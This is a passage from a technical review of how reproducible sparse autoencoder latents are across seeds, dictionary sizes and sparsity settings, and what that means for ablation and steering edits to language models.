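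Ablation gives different results in the two sets. At 2 a.m. (30 degrees), ablating the strongest latent in the original set leaves a vector of length 0.5 pointing to 6 a.m. In the turned set, it leaves a vector of length 0.26 pointing to 9 p.m. Neither vector is on the circle, so neither represents a time the model would normally store.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such equally valid descriptions explain part of the instability across seeds, and that steering with single latents is often unreliable because it leaves the manifold. Both explanations are plausible, but their main experiments examine how dictionaries represent manifolds and do not measure how much instability the equally valid descriptions cause. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish between capture, where a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, and tiling, where different latents cover different parts. The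 SAEs they trained on Llama fell in between, spreading each manifold over many partly redundant latents. On the manifold of calendar years, for example, some latents responded to the final digit, activating on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

How an SAE divides up a manifold also depends on its activation function. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the geometry that each type of SAE assumes. ReLU and JumpReLU latents are each active on one side of a flat boundary, so these SAEs work best when such a boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK latents compete to be active, which suits concepts that differ in angle, but a fixed k assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit these assumptions. Two types of SAE could therefore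 each be perfectly reproducible and still give different latents to ablate for the same concept.

### What the theorems imply for each edit

Suppose two SAEs have matching latents with directions d and d′ of length 1 and values z and z′ on some token. The difference between clamping both to c satisfies

$$\lVert (c-z)\,d - (c-z')\,d' \rVert \le |z-z'| + |c-z'|\,\lVert d-d'\rVert$$

For ablation (c = 0), a guarantee must therefore cover the values as well as the directions. For a strong clamp, the second term dominates, and the effect of a small difference in direction grows with the strength of the edit.

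Steering doesn't use the codes, so a theorem that guarantees unique directions is enough to make it well defined, once the engineer has chosen their lengths and signs. If two matched directions point opposite ways, steering by 10 in one dictionary corresponds to steering by −10 in the other. The average cosine of 0.81 on Pythia is below the 0.875 that steering needs to meet Li's bound at the edited layer.

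When a concept spans a plane, the theory may uniquely determine the plane but not the latents within it. Removing everything in the plane is then a well-defined edit, but ablating one of its latents is not, as with dictionaries A and B.

The guarantees for codes also apply only to activations like those in the training data, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. They can cover the value that an ablation subtracts, because the encoder computes it before the edit, but not the result of running the encoder again afterward, since the edited activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces. The guarantees therefore don't apply when an engineer reads the other latents after a strong clamp to check for side effects, even if the dictionary meets every condition on ordinary text.

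## Measuring agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds

Trained SAEs fall well short of the conditions in the uniqueness theorems, so the practical way to test whether a latent is reproducible is to train the SAE again. Researchers keep the activations, their order and all the settings fixed, change only the seed, and compare the resulting dictionaries, so any differences come from the random starting weights. It helps to check that the seeds really differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that every SAE in Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2 started from the same seed, so a close match between two of those SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting point.

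### Matching latents and scoring the matches

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so any comparison has to start by deciding which latents correspond. The simplest rule pairs each latent with the nearest decoder direction in the other dictionary. Averaging the resulting cosines gives the mean maximum cosine:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

Under this rule, several latents can have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing π with the largest total cosine. Song and colleagues average the absolute cosines of such a pairing and call the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

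$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Suppose one dictionary consists of three perpendicular directions. A second dictionary contains the first two of these and a near copy of the first, tilted slightly toward the second, that has a cosine of 0.95 with the first. If we match each direction in the second dictionary to the closest one in the first dictionary, the mean maximum cosine is 0.98, even though the second dictionary has nothing like the third direction. If we start from the first dictionary instead, it is 0.67. PW-MCC is also 0.67, because it pairs directions one to one and so matches the near copy with the third direction, at a cosine of zero. But someone who wants to steer along the near copy could use the first direction as a good substitute, which the PW-MCC score doesn't reflect.

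The choice of pairing rule seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs most latents with their nearest neighbour. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that both rules gave almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.98. The nearest-neighbour rule takes much less computation, since the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. Song and colleagues needed a few hours to run the Hungarian algorithm on 65,536 latents.

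PW-MCC also takes the absolute value of cosine similarity, so a direction and its exact opposite get a perfect score. In an SAE whose latents can't be negative, those two latents push the activation in opposite directions. The score is an average over all latents, including dead ones, so it doesn't measure how well any particular latent matches.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder rows and the decoder directions, and count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the fraction of latents shared under this rule alongside the mean maximum cosine, after removing latents whose encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine of 0.1 or less, most of which collapsed in training. The rule treats a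 latent whose best cosine is 0.69 the same as one at 0.1, and it doesn't compare the codes themselves.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measure code consistency directly in *Beyond SAEs*. They pair latents by decoder direction, then correlate each pair's values over the same inputs. Across six standard SAE designs tested on two vision models and two language models, consistency averaged about 0.71 for directions and 0.57 for codes. None of the six designs did well on both. But the correlation ignores scale. If one latent's values are always half its partner's, the correlation is 1, but ablating that latent removes half as much.

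Duplicate latents can inflate all of these scores, because two dictionaries that each hold many copies of the same few directions will match very well. One training variant that Choi and colleagues tried reached an average decoder cosine of 0.84 on Pythia-160M, but 3,191 of its 12,288 latents were near copies of others, and the score dropped once they removed the copies.

For someone planning an edit, the most relevant measure is the reappearance probability, because it describes a single latent. Gerasimov and colleagues take one SAE as the anchor, train N others, and compute

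$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

One measure of agreement for latent i is the share of other training runs whose dictionaries contain a direction close to that of latent i. A latent is called stable if this share is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The measure ignores the encoder, and it counts a match with cosine similarity 0.71 the same as one with 0.99.

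### Results of the main seed studies

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Two such SAEs trained from different seeds shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. On Pythia, the cosine similarities between matched latents formed two groups, one for close counterparts and one for largely unrelated pairs.

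With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a counterpart in each run, only about 1% would have none in all eight. So the 42% is an average over latents that reappear reliably and latents that hardly ever do. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the unmatched share as the number of seeds grew, and the best fit levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never have a counterpart.

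Unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but many had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. An engineer with only the second SAE might never learn that the citation latent existed.

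Song and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. Frequently active latents agreed best. On Pythia, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for latents active about once per million tokens to 0.96 for the most active ones. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, with many unmatched latents that were quite active. Song and colleagues also had a language model rate the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with the lowest cosine similarities averaged 1.7, while those above 0.58 averaged 8.3.

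In the largest study, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. In their comparison of SAE types, about 52% of the latents in this setting were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% appeared in some runs but not others. With more training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly. Across models, the unstable share varied from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M with 65,536 latents.

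These headline numbers are not directly comparable, because each counts something different:

| Study | Result | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 42% (Pythia), 30% (Llama) | Latents with the same partner by encoder and decoder in one other SAE, both cosines at least 0.7 |
| Paulo and Belrose | about 35% (Pythia) | Latents with no such partner in any of eight other SAEs |
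| Song and colleagues | 0.82 (Pythia), 0.79 (Gemma) | Average cosine over all matched pairs, dead latents included |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 0.75 (GPT-2) | Average share of 95 other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | about 8% (GPT-2) | Latents found in at most 5% of the other SAEs after 10 billion training tokens |

### What the unstable latents do

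Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether unstable latents matter to the model. They removed randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction, passed the result to later layers, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Because unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Together, four unstable latents are active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent. Removing the unstable latents still did only modest damage, while removing the stable ones did much more. The same was true of explained variance.

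Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. Explanations of unstable latents often mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time from the explanations alone.

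This is reassuring for someone checking whether a dictionary captures most of what the model computes, but less so for someone making a safety edit. The damage is averaged over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare dangerous behaviour could barely affect that average and still be the one the engineer needs.

Individual unstable latents do not reappear across runs, but as a group they occupy a similar region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the size of this region by effective rank, which is lower when directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable group also accounted well for the unstable latents in another. This suggests that SAEs trained from different seeds often use different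 axes for the same region, as in the earlier example of the four latents on a circle.

The evidence for a shared region is weaker than it may seem, because a random 500-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space would on average capture 65% of the squared length of any direction.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that the proposed mechanism can work. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, eight active at a time. Eighty were generic, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the generic directions almost perfectly, but latents for the twenty in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. That fits the theory, because directions crowded into one plane violate the spark condition. The SAEs did recover the plane itself much better than chance. Gerasimov and colleagues note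 that the test does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises the same way.

### Whether TopK or ReLU is steadier

The studies contradict each other on which SAE design gives more reproducible latents. Song and colleagues found a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU with an L1 penalty on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 and 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B. But Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs shared more latents than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU latents more stable. With about 62 latents active per token, 81% of their ReLU latents were stable and 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK with 64 active.

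Dead latents probably explain much of the conflict. A latent that dies early in training gets no further signal and keeps a nearly random direction, which lowers any average over the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues used a loss term to revive dead latents. Song and colleagues did not, and their ReLU SAEs had many latents that were dead or almost never active. If dead latents score about 0.15 and live ones 0.8, a dictionary with half its latents dead averages about 0.48, close to the ReLU figure on Pythia.

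Agreement also depends on the settings. For each design, Song and colleagues selected the setting with the highest PW-MCC, which for TopK on Pythia was k = 20. Agreement tends to be higher when k is small. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. On Pythia, each design's best setting was at the edge of the range tested, so either design might score higher outside that range.

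Paulo and Belrose give a plausible reason why TopK is less consistent across seeds. Its activation function is discontinuous, so a tiny change can push a latent out of the top k and set its value to zero. They suggest this makes it easier for different runs to settle on different solutions.

On balance, the latents that a ReLU SAE uses seem more reproducible than those a TopK SAE uses, but the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 explained less of the variance (83%, against 89% for TopK). ReLU's advantage in reproducibility may also be somewhat overstated, because Choi and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs contain many duplicate latents. Anyone comparing designs should therefore report the shares of dead and duplicate latents along with the agreement score.

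### How close a cosine of 0.7 is

A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is far closer than chance. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones is only about 0.14. A match at 0.7 is therefore good evidence that two training runs responded to something in common.

A high shared fraction or reappearance probability is poor evidence that latents are interchangeable. The earlier dictionaries A and B have matched cosines of 0.707, so all their latents would count as shared, and every reappearance probability would be 1. Yet ablating one of A's latents instead of its match in B misses Li's bound by a wide margin. Steering also misses the bound at the edited layer, because it needs a cosine of at least 0.875. Factor analysts also use a stricter threshold, requiring at least 0.95 before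 they treat two factors as equal.

The threshold makes more sense for Paulo and Belrose's purpose. Their cosines fell into two groups, so a cut-off between the groups separates latents that have some counterpart from those that have none. Gerasimov and colleagues found that varying the threshold did not change the ranking of SAE designs, although a stricter threshold left fewer stable latents in every design. An engineer editing a latent should report its actual cosines. Li recommends reporting how many pairs also have similar effects on the model's output.

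### Comparisons with random dictionaries and random models

An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports the average matched cosine next to the same figure for two random dictionaries of equal size. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* makes this comparison for every stability score. With little training, the reconstruction error could appear to have settled while the similarity of the decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the directions agree more, but agreement between the latents' activations and effects lagged behind.

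Random directions are a lenient baseline because real activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions. Two dictionaries that only follow the main directions of the data would agree with each other more than random directions do. A stricter test is to train SAEs on an untrained language model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether explanation scores differ between trained and random models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and either replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance or used the weights from before training. They then trained SAEs on the trained and random versions, had a language model explain 100 latents per SAE, and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the larger models, the scores for the trained and random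 versions were very similar. As a control, they fed a trained model random vectors in place of its word embeddings, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The latents themselves did differ. In the random models, they mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while in the trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues argue that a good average explanation score can come from patterns in the text that even random weights preserve, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. Armstrong and Soelberg could similarly name factors in random numbers.

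When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, many latents still got high detection scores, but the share that was stable across seeds fell sharply at a wide range of thresholds. Agreement across seeds can therefore reveal a failure that explanation scores miss. It can't show that the model uses a latent or that the latent's label is right.

### How many seeds a single latent needs

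Song and colleagues say that two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate of PW-MCC. That is reasonable for an average over thousands of latents, but a single latent gives only one match or miss per additional run. If it finds a match in all of n other SAEs, the 95% lower confidence bound on its reappearance probability is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

A latent with a lower probability than this would have less than a 5% chance of matching every time.

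| Other SAEs, all with a match | Lower bound on reappearance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

Five matches out of five rule out only reappearance probabilities below 0.55. Showing that a latent reappears at least 95% of the time takes 59 further seeds without a miss, or 93 with one miss. Song and colleagues needed up to two days on one A100 processor to train each SAE on Gemma-2-2B, so training the original and 59 more could take 120 days of processor time, and few projects will do this for a large model.

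The amount of evidence here depends on the number of training runs, not the number of pairwise comparisons. Nine SAEs give 36 pairs, but these pairs are not independent, and each latent in the anchor SAE can still be checked for a match in only eight other SAEs.

Screening many latents makes the problem worse. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.75 has a 24% chance of matching in all five other runs, so if an engineer screens many candidates and keeps those that match in all five, some of them will be only moderately reproducible. One remedy is to choose the latent using some of the seeds and test it on the others. The engineer can also consider how many of the dictionary's latents are stable, since matching in every run is stronger evidence when half of them are stable than when hardly any are.

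Training with a few seeds is much better for detecting an unreliable latent than for confirming a reliable one. A latent that reappears in 95% of runs would be missing from two or more of five runs only about 2% of the time, so an engineer who sees two misses can reasonably stop and look for another latent.

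## Checking what changes with dictionary size

The seed studies hold the number of latents fixed, but an engineer has to choose that number. A latent that appears under every seed at one dictionary size may not exist at another. In a larger dictionary, a concept that had one latent may be split among several narrower ones. A latent may also combine two concepts, or stop responding to some of the cases its label covers. Each of these changes affects an edit differently.

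### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues give the best-known example of feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent that was active throughout base64 strings, which encode binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three base64 latents: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text.

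Ablating the broad latent changes every base64 token, while ablating the letters latent changes only some of them. Suppose the broad latent removes a vector of the same length from every base64 token, and the letters latent removes the same vector but is active on only 60% of the tokens. Li's relative squared error between the two ablations is then 0.4, above his bound of 0.25, because ablating the letters latent does nothing on the other 40%. Ablating all three narrow latents would come much closer to ablating the broad one.

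Steering depends less on this split, because the letters and digits latents mostly raise the probability of the same next tokens. The main difference is that the digits latent raises the probability of other digits much less than the letters latent does. Neighbouring digits usually form a single token, so a second digit token rarely follows the first. The split therefore reflects a real difference in what the model should predict.

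Some splits are harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L" in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Both are easy to find, so an engineer who wants to affect every token starting with L can edit both.

### One latent combines two concepts

Composition is harder to undo. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates one. Both dictionaries reconstruct every object exactly, but the larger one has a lower sparsity penalty.

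Let b and s be perpendicular unit vectors for blue and square, and let a blue square have the activation b + s. In the small dictionary, ablating the "blue" latent leaves s, a square without a colour. In the large dictionary, the only active latent has direction (b + s)/√2 and value √2, so ablating it leaves the zero vector. Measured against removing only b, this edit has a relative squared error of 1, the same as making no edit.

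An engineer with the large dictionary who wants to "remove blue" has to choose among several edits:

| Edit in the large dictionary | A blue square becomes | A blue circle becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate "blue square" | nothing | a blue circle |
| Ablate all three blue latents | nothing | nothing |
| Replace each blue latent with the average of the three colours for that shape | a square with a third of each colour | a circle with a third of each colour |
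| Replace each blue latent with the red one for that shape | a red square | a red circle |

None of these gives s. No combination of the nine directions can remove blue alone, even with negative weights. Each direction contains equal amounts of colour and shape, so any weighted sum of them does too, whereas b contains only colour. But "turn blue into red" gives the same result in both dictionaries, because subtracting "blue square" and adding "red square" cancels the shape. Replacing a concept can therefore be well defined at both sizes even when removing it is not.

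### A broad latent develops exceptions

The third change, absorption, is the hardest to notice. In the earlier example of "short" and "starts with S", the narrow latent takes over part of the broad latent's direction, and the broad latent stops activating on that word. The sparsity penalty favors this because one active latent can reconstruct the token's activation as well as two.

Chanin and colleagues traced this in Gemma-2-2B by prompting the model for the first letter of various words. One latent was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active. They had also trained a linear probe, a classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation on "short" was about five times the main latent's on other S tokens, so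 it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating it damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the probe direction from the latent before ablating it, the effect almost disappeared.

Ablating the "starts with S" latent therefore leaves the first-letter information for "short" in place, while ablating the "short" latent also removes that information. Cosine similarity between decoder directions would not reveal this, since the broad latent can keep the same direction but stop activating on particular words. If a latent for deceptive statements had similar gaps, ablating it would leave some deception in place, even though its top-activating passages would still look right.

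Across the public Gemma 2 SAEs, absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports highest average rates of about 0.35. These are probably underestimates, because the measure counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. The review notes that the proof covers only one simple family of dictionaries with perpendicular directions, so it does not show that absorption occurs in the best possible dictionary.

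*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* offers the more general explanation that an optimal dictionary favours latents that can switch off separately. "Starts with S" can't be off while "short" is on, so training tends to rearrange the pair.

Gaps also occur where there is no obvious hierarchy. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a latent, then measured the latent's sensitivity, the share of new passages on which it was active. In a Gemma 2 SAE with a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 tested latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 were active on half of the new passages or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the latent. Average sensitivity fell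 as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs tested. The test excluded 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries, many of them too rare to test, so it provides little evidence about latents for rare behaviour.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which must be unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

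Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If adding a latent lowers the error, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If adding it raises the error, the SAE now represents the same thing twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent and replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE with it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE, counting those below 0.7 as novel. For two Gemma 2 SAEs, a cut-off of 0.4 worked better.

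When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents were novel by this rule, and adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues could move gradually from each size to the next, up to 12,288, by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest. The swaps usually reduced the number of active latents, which suggests that much of the extra capacity went into describing the same information more sparsely. Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

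### Dividing latents with meta-SAEs

The other method is the meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-latents per direction on average and explained 55% of the variance.

The latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test of such decompositions, GPT-4o-mini used the explanations of a latent's meta-latents to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and replacing their directions with that SAE's made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

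If the decomposition is right, ablating the "Einstein" latent also removes some of the direction for scientists. That may be acceptable to someone who wants the model to forget Einstein. The side effect is less likely to be acceptable for the Android operating system latent, whose parts include a direction for Californian cities.

### Which requirement each experiment refutes

Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, because each lacked information that a larger one had. It can't show that the largest one is, though reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

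The meta-SAE is weaker evidence against indivisibility. Any vector can be written as a sum of others, so dividing a direction doesn't prove that the model uses the parts. The meta-SAE also left 45% of the variance unexplained, and it has its own size, seed and sparsity level. The best support for the decomposition is that an SAE trained separately on the model's activations found similar parts.

Neither experiment was mainly a test of uniqueness. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, so the stronger evidence against uniqueness comes from the seed studies. Together, the results are a good reason not to treat the latents of any existing SAE as canonical units. They do not rule out that the model has such units, and Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether it does.

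### Whether splitting is real structure

One reply is that a larger dictionary describes the same model in more detail. Bricken and colleagues found that a general latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower one for machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". If the model treats these contexts differently, an SAE that separates them describes the model more accurately.

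Till (2024) disputes this reading in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, arguing that the model may have one direction for "the" and others for each subject, and that the sparsity penalty makes the SAE store their common combinations. The effects on the next word fit both accounts, since the sum of "the" and "machine learning" would also make "dataset" more likely. Till proposes checking whether the combined direction is roughly the sum of its supposed parts. The meta-SAE results suggest that it often is, at least in part.

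Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model has a fixed list of directions, which they call atoms. They prove that, if concepts vary independently enough and the SAE has the right sparsity, an undersized dictionary recovers the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. Many latents should therefore reappear in every larger dictionary.

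One test used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents.

The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting will return in a larger dictionary. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for all three, an SAE learns mostly "pet". With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately. Ablating the dog latent therefore also removes "pet" when there are two latents, but not when there are three and each has learned its own atom.

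Peng and colleagues found this pattern for text beginning with the letter a. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active in each group.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. The stitching and meta-SAE experiments can't separate the effect of a larger dictionary from the effect of too few active latents, because all eight GPT-2 SAEs had only 35 to 44 latents active per token.

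This is encouraging for edits, but it does not make them well defined. Peng and colleagues did not test the residual stream of a language model, where most edits are made. Their threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is too loose to show that edits agree. Their theorem that the full list is unique also requires every combination of concepts to occur in varying amounts, and objects that each have one colour and one shape do not meet that condition.

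Even under their theory, the directions of a broad concept and a narrow one that implies it are not unique. Suppose one dictionary represents "pet" and "dog" with perpendicular unit vectors p and q, so a text about a dog has the activation p + q. Another dictionary can use q − 0.5p as its dog direction and give the pet latent a value of 1.5, since 1.5p + (q − 0.5p) = p + q. Both dictionaries activate the same latents on every text about a dog. But ablating "pet" removes p in the first and 1.5p in the second. The relative squared error is 0.25, which is exactly Li's limit, so a larger shift would make the edit fail.

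### Training several sizes at once

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep broad and narrow latents in the same dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Its first 2,048 latents have to rebuild the activation on their own, and so do its first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Apart from a term that revives dead latents, the loss is

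$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and "short" comes later, the broad latent can't go silent on "short" without raising the error of the smallest reconstruction.

With 40 latents active per token, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. They also did better when Bussmann and colleagues ablated the latents for one class of text and checked whether classifiers for other classes still worked. The drawbacks were modest. Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

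This makes a Matryoshka SAE a sensible choice for editing a broad concept, but a researcher still chooses the nested sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes because the right one depends on the task. In their tests, the best size for detecting a concept with one latent varied between datasets, while targeted removal of a concept tended to get worse as dictionaries grew. This advice is reasonable when someone can test the dictionary on the task. It gives less support to a general claim like "we removed deception from the model", since a different size might have removed something else.

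### The wrong number of active latents

A poorly chosen L0, the average number of latents active per token, can make a dictionary of any size learn the wrong directions. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from five perpendicular directions, with an average of two present at a time. One direction tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialized another SAE at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, and training mixed some of that direction into the latents for the other four. When the direction instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, training mixed in a negative amount of it.

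The mixing happens because it improves reconstruction. In a larger test with 50 directions and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lowest error at a given sparsity would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary. An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct.

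On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, SAEs with 32,768 latents detected known concepts best at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that these low values help explain disappointing steering results, because steering along a mixed direction adds parts of several concepts at once. To choose an L0, they compare how much the decoder directions overlap at different values. They say this method is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one.

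This advice conflicts with choosing the sparsity level by agreement between seeds, because agreement tended to be higher when few latents were active. Both findings can be right, since correlations in the data may lead every run to learn the same mixture of concepts. An engineer who tunes only for reproducibility could end up with latents that consistently combine concepts.

A strong penalty can also merge narrow concepts into a broad one. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a single shared direction becomes cheaper than separate latents for k related concepts that are active together. The threshold is

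$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

where α is the size of the part of each concept that the shared direction leaves out. For two concepts with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. In this model, whether an engineer can edit the concepts separately depends on a training setting.

A dictionary that is too small has a similar effect. In a 4,096-latent SAE, Peng and colleagues found a latent that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The 131,072-latent SAE had separate latents for these. Using a smaller dictionary to avoid splitting can therefore cause other side effects.

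### Redundant latents with several meanings

Problems like these may be worse among the latents that matter most to the reconstruction. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and ranked latents by their average share of total activation. They tested each latent's explanation by asking a language model to order three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This small difference appeared in Matryoshka SAEs, but they found no significant difference in JumpReLU SAEs. The top quarter also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average, counting pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

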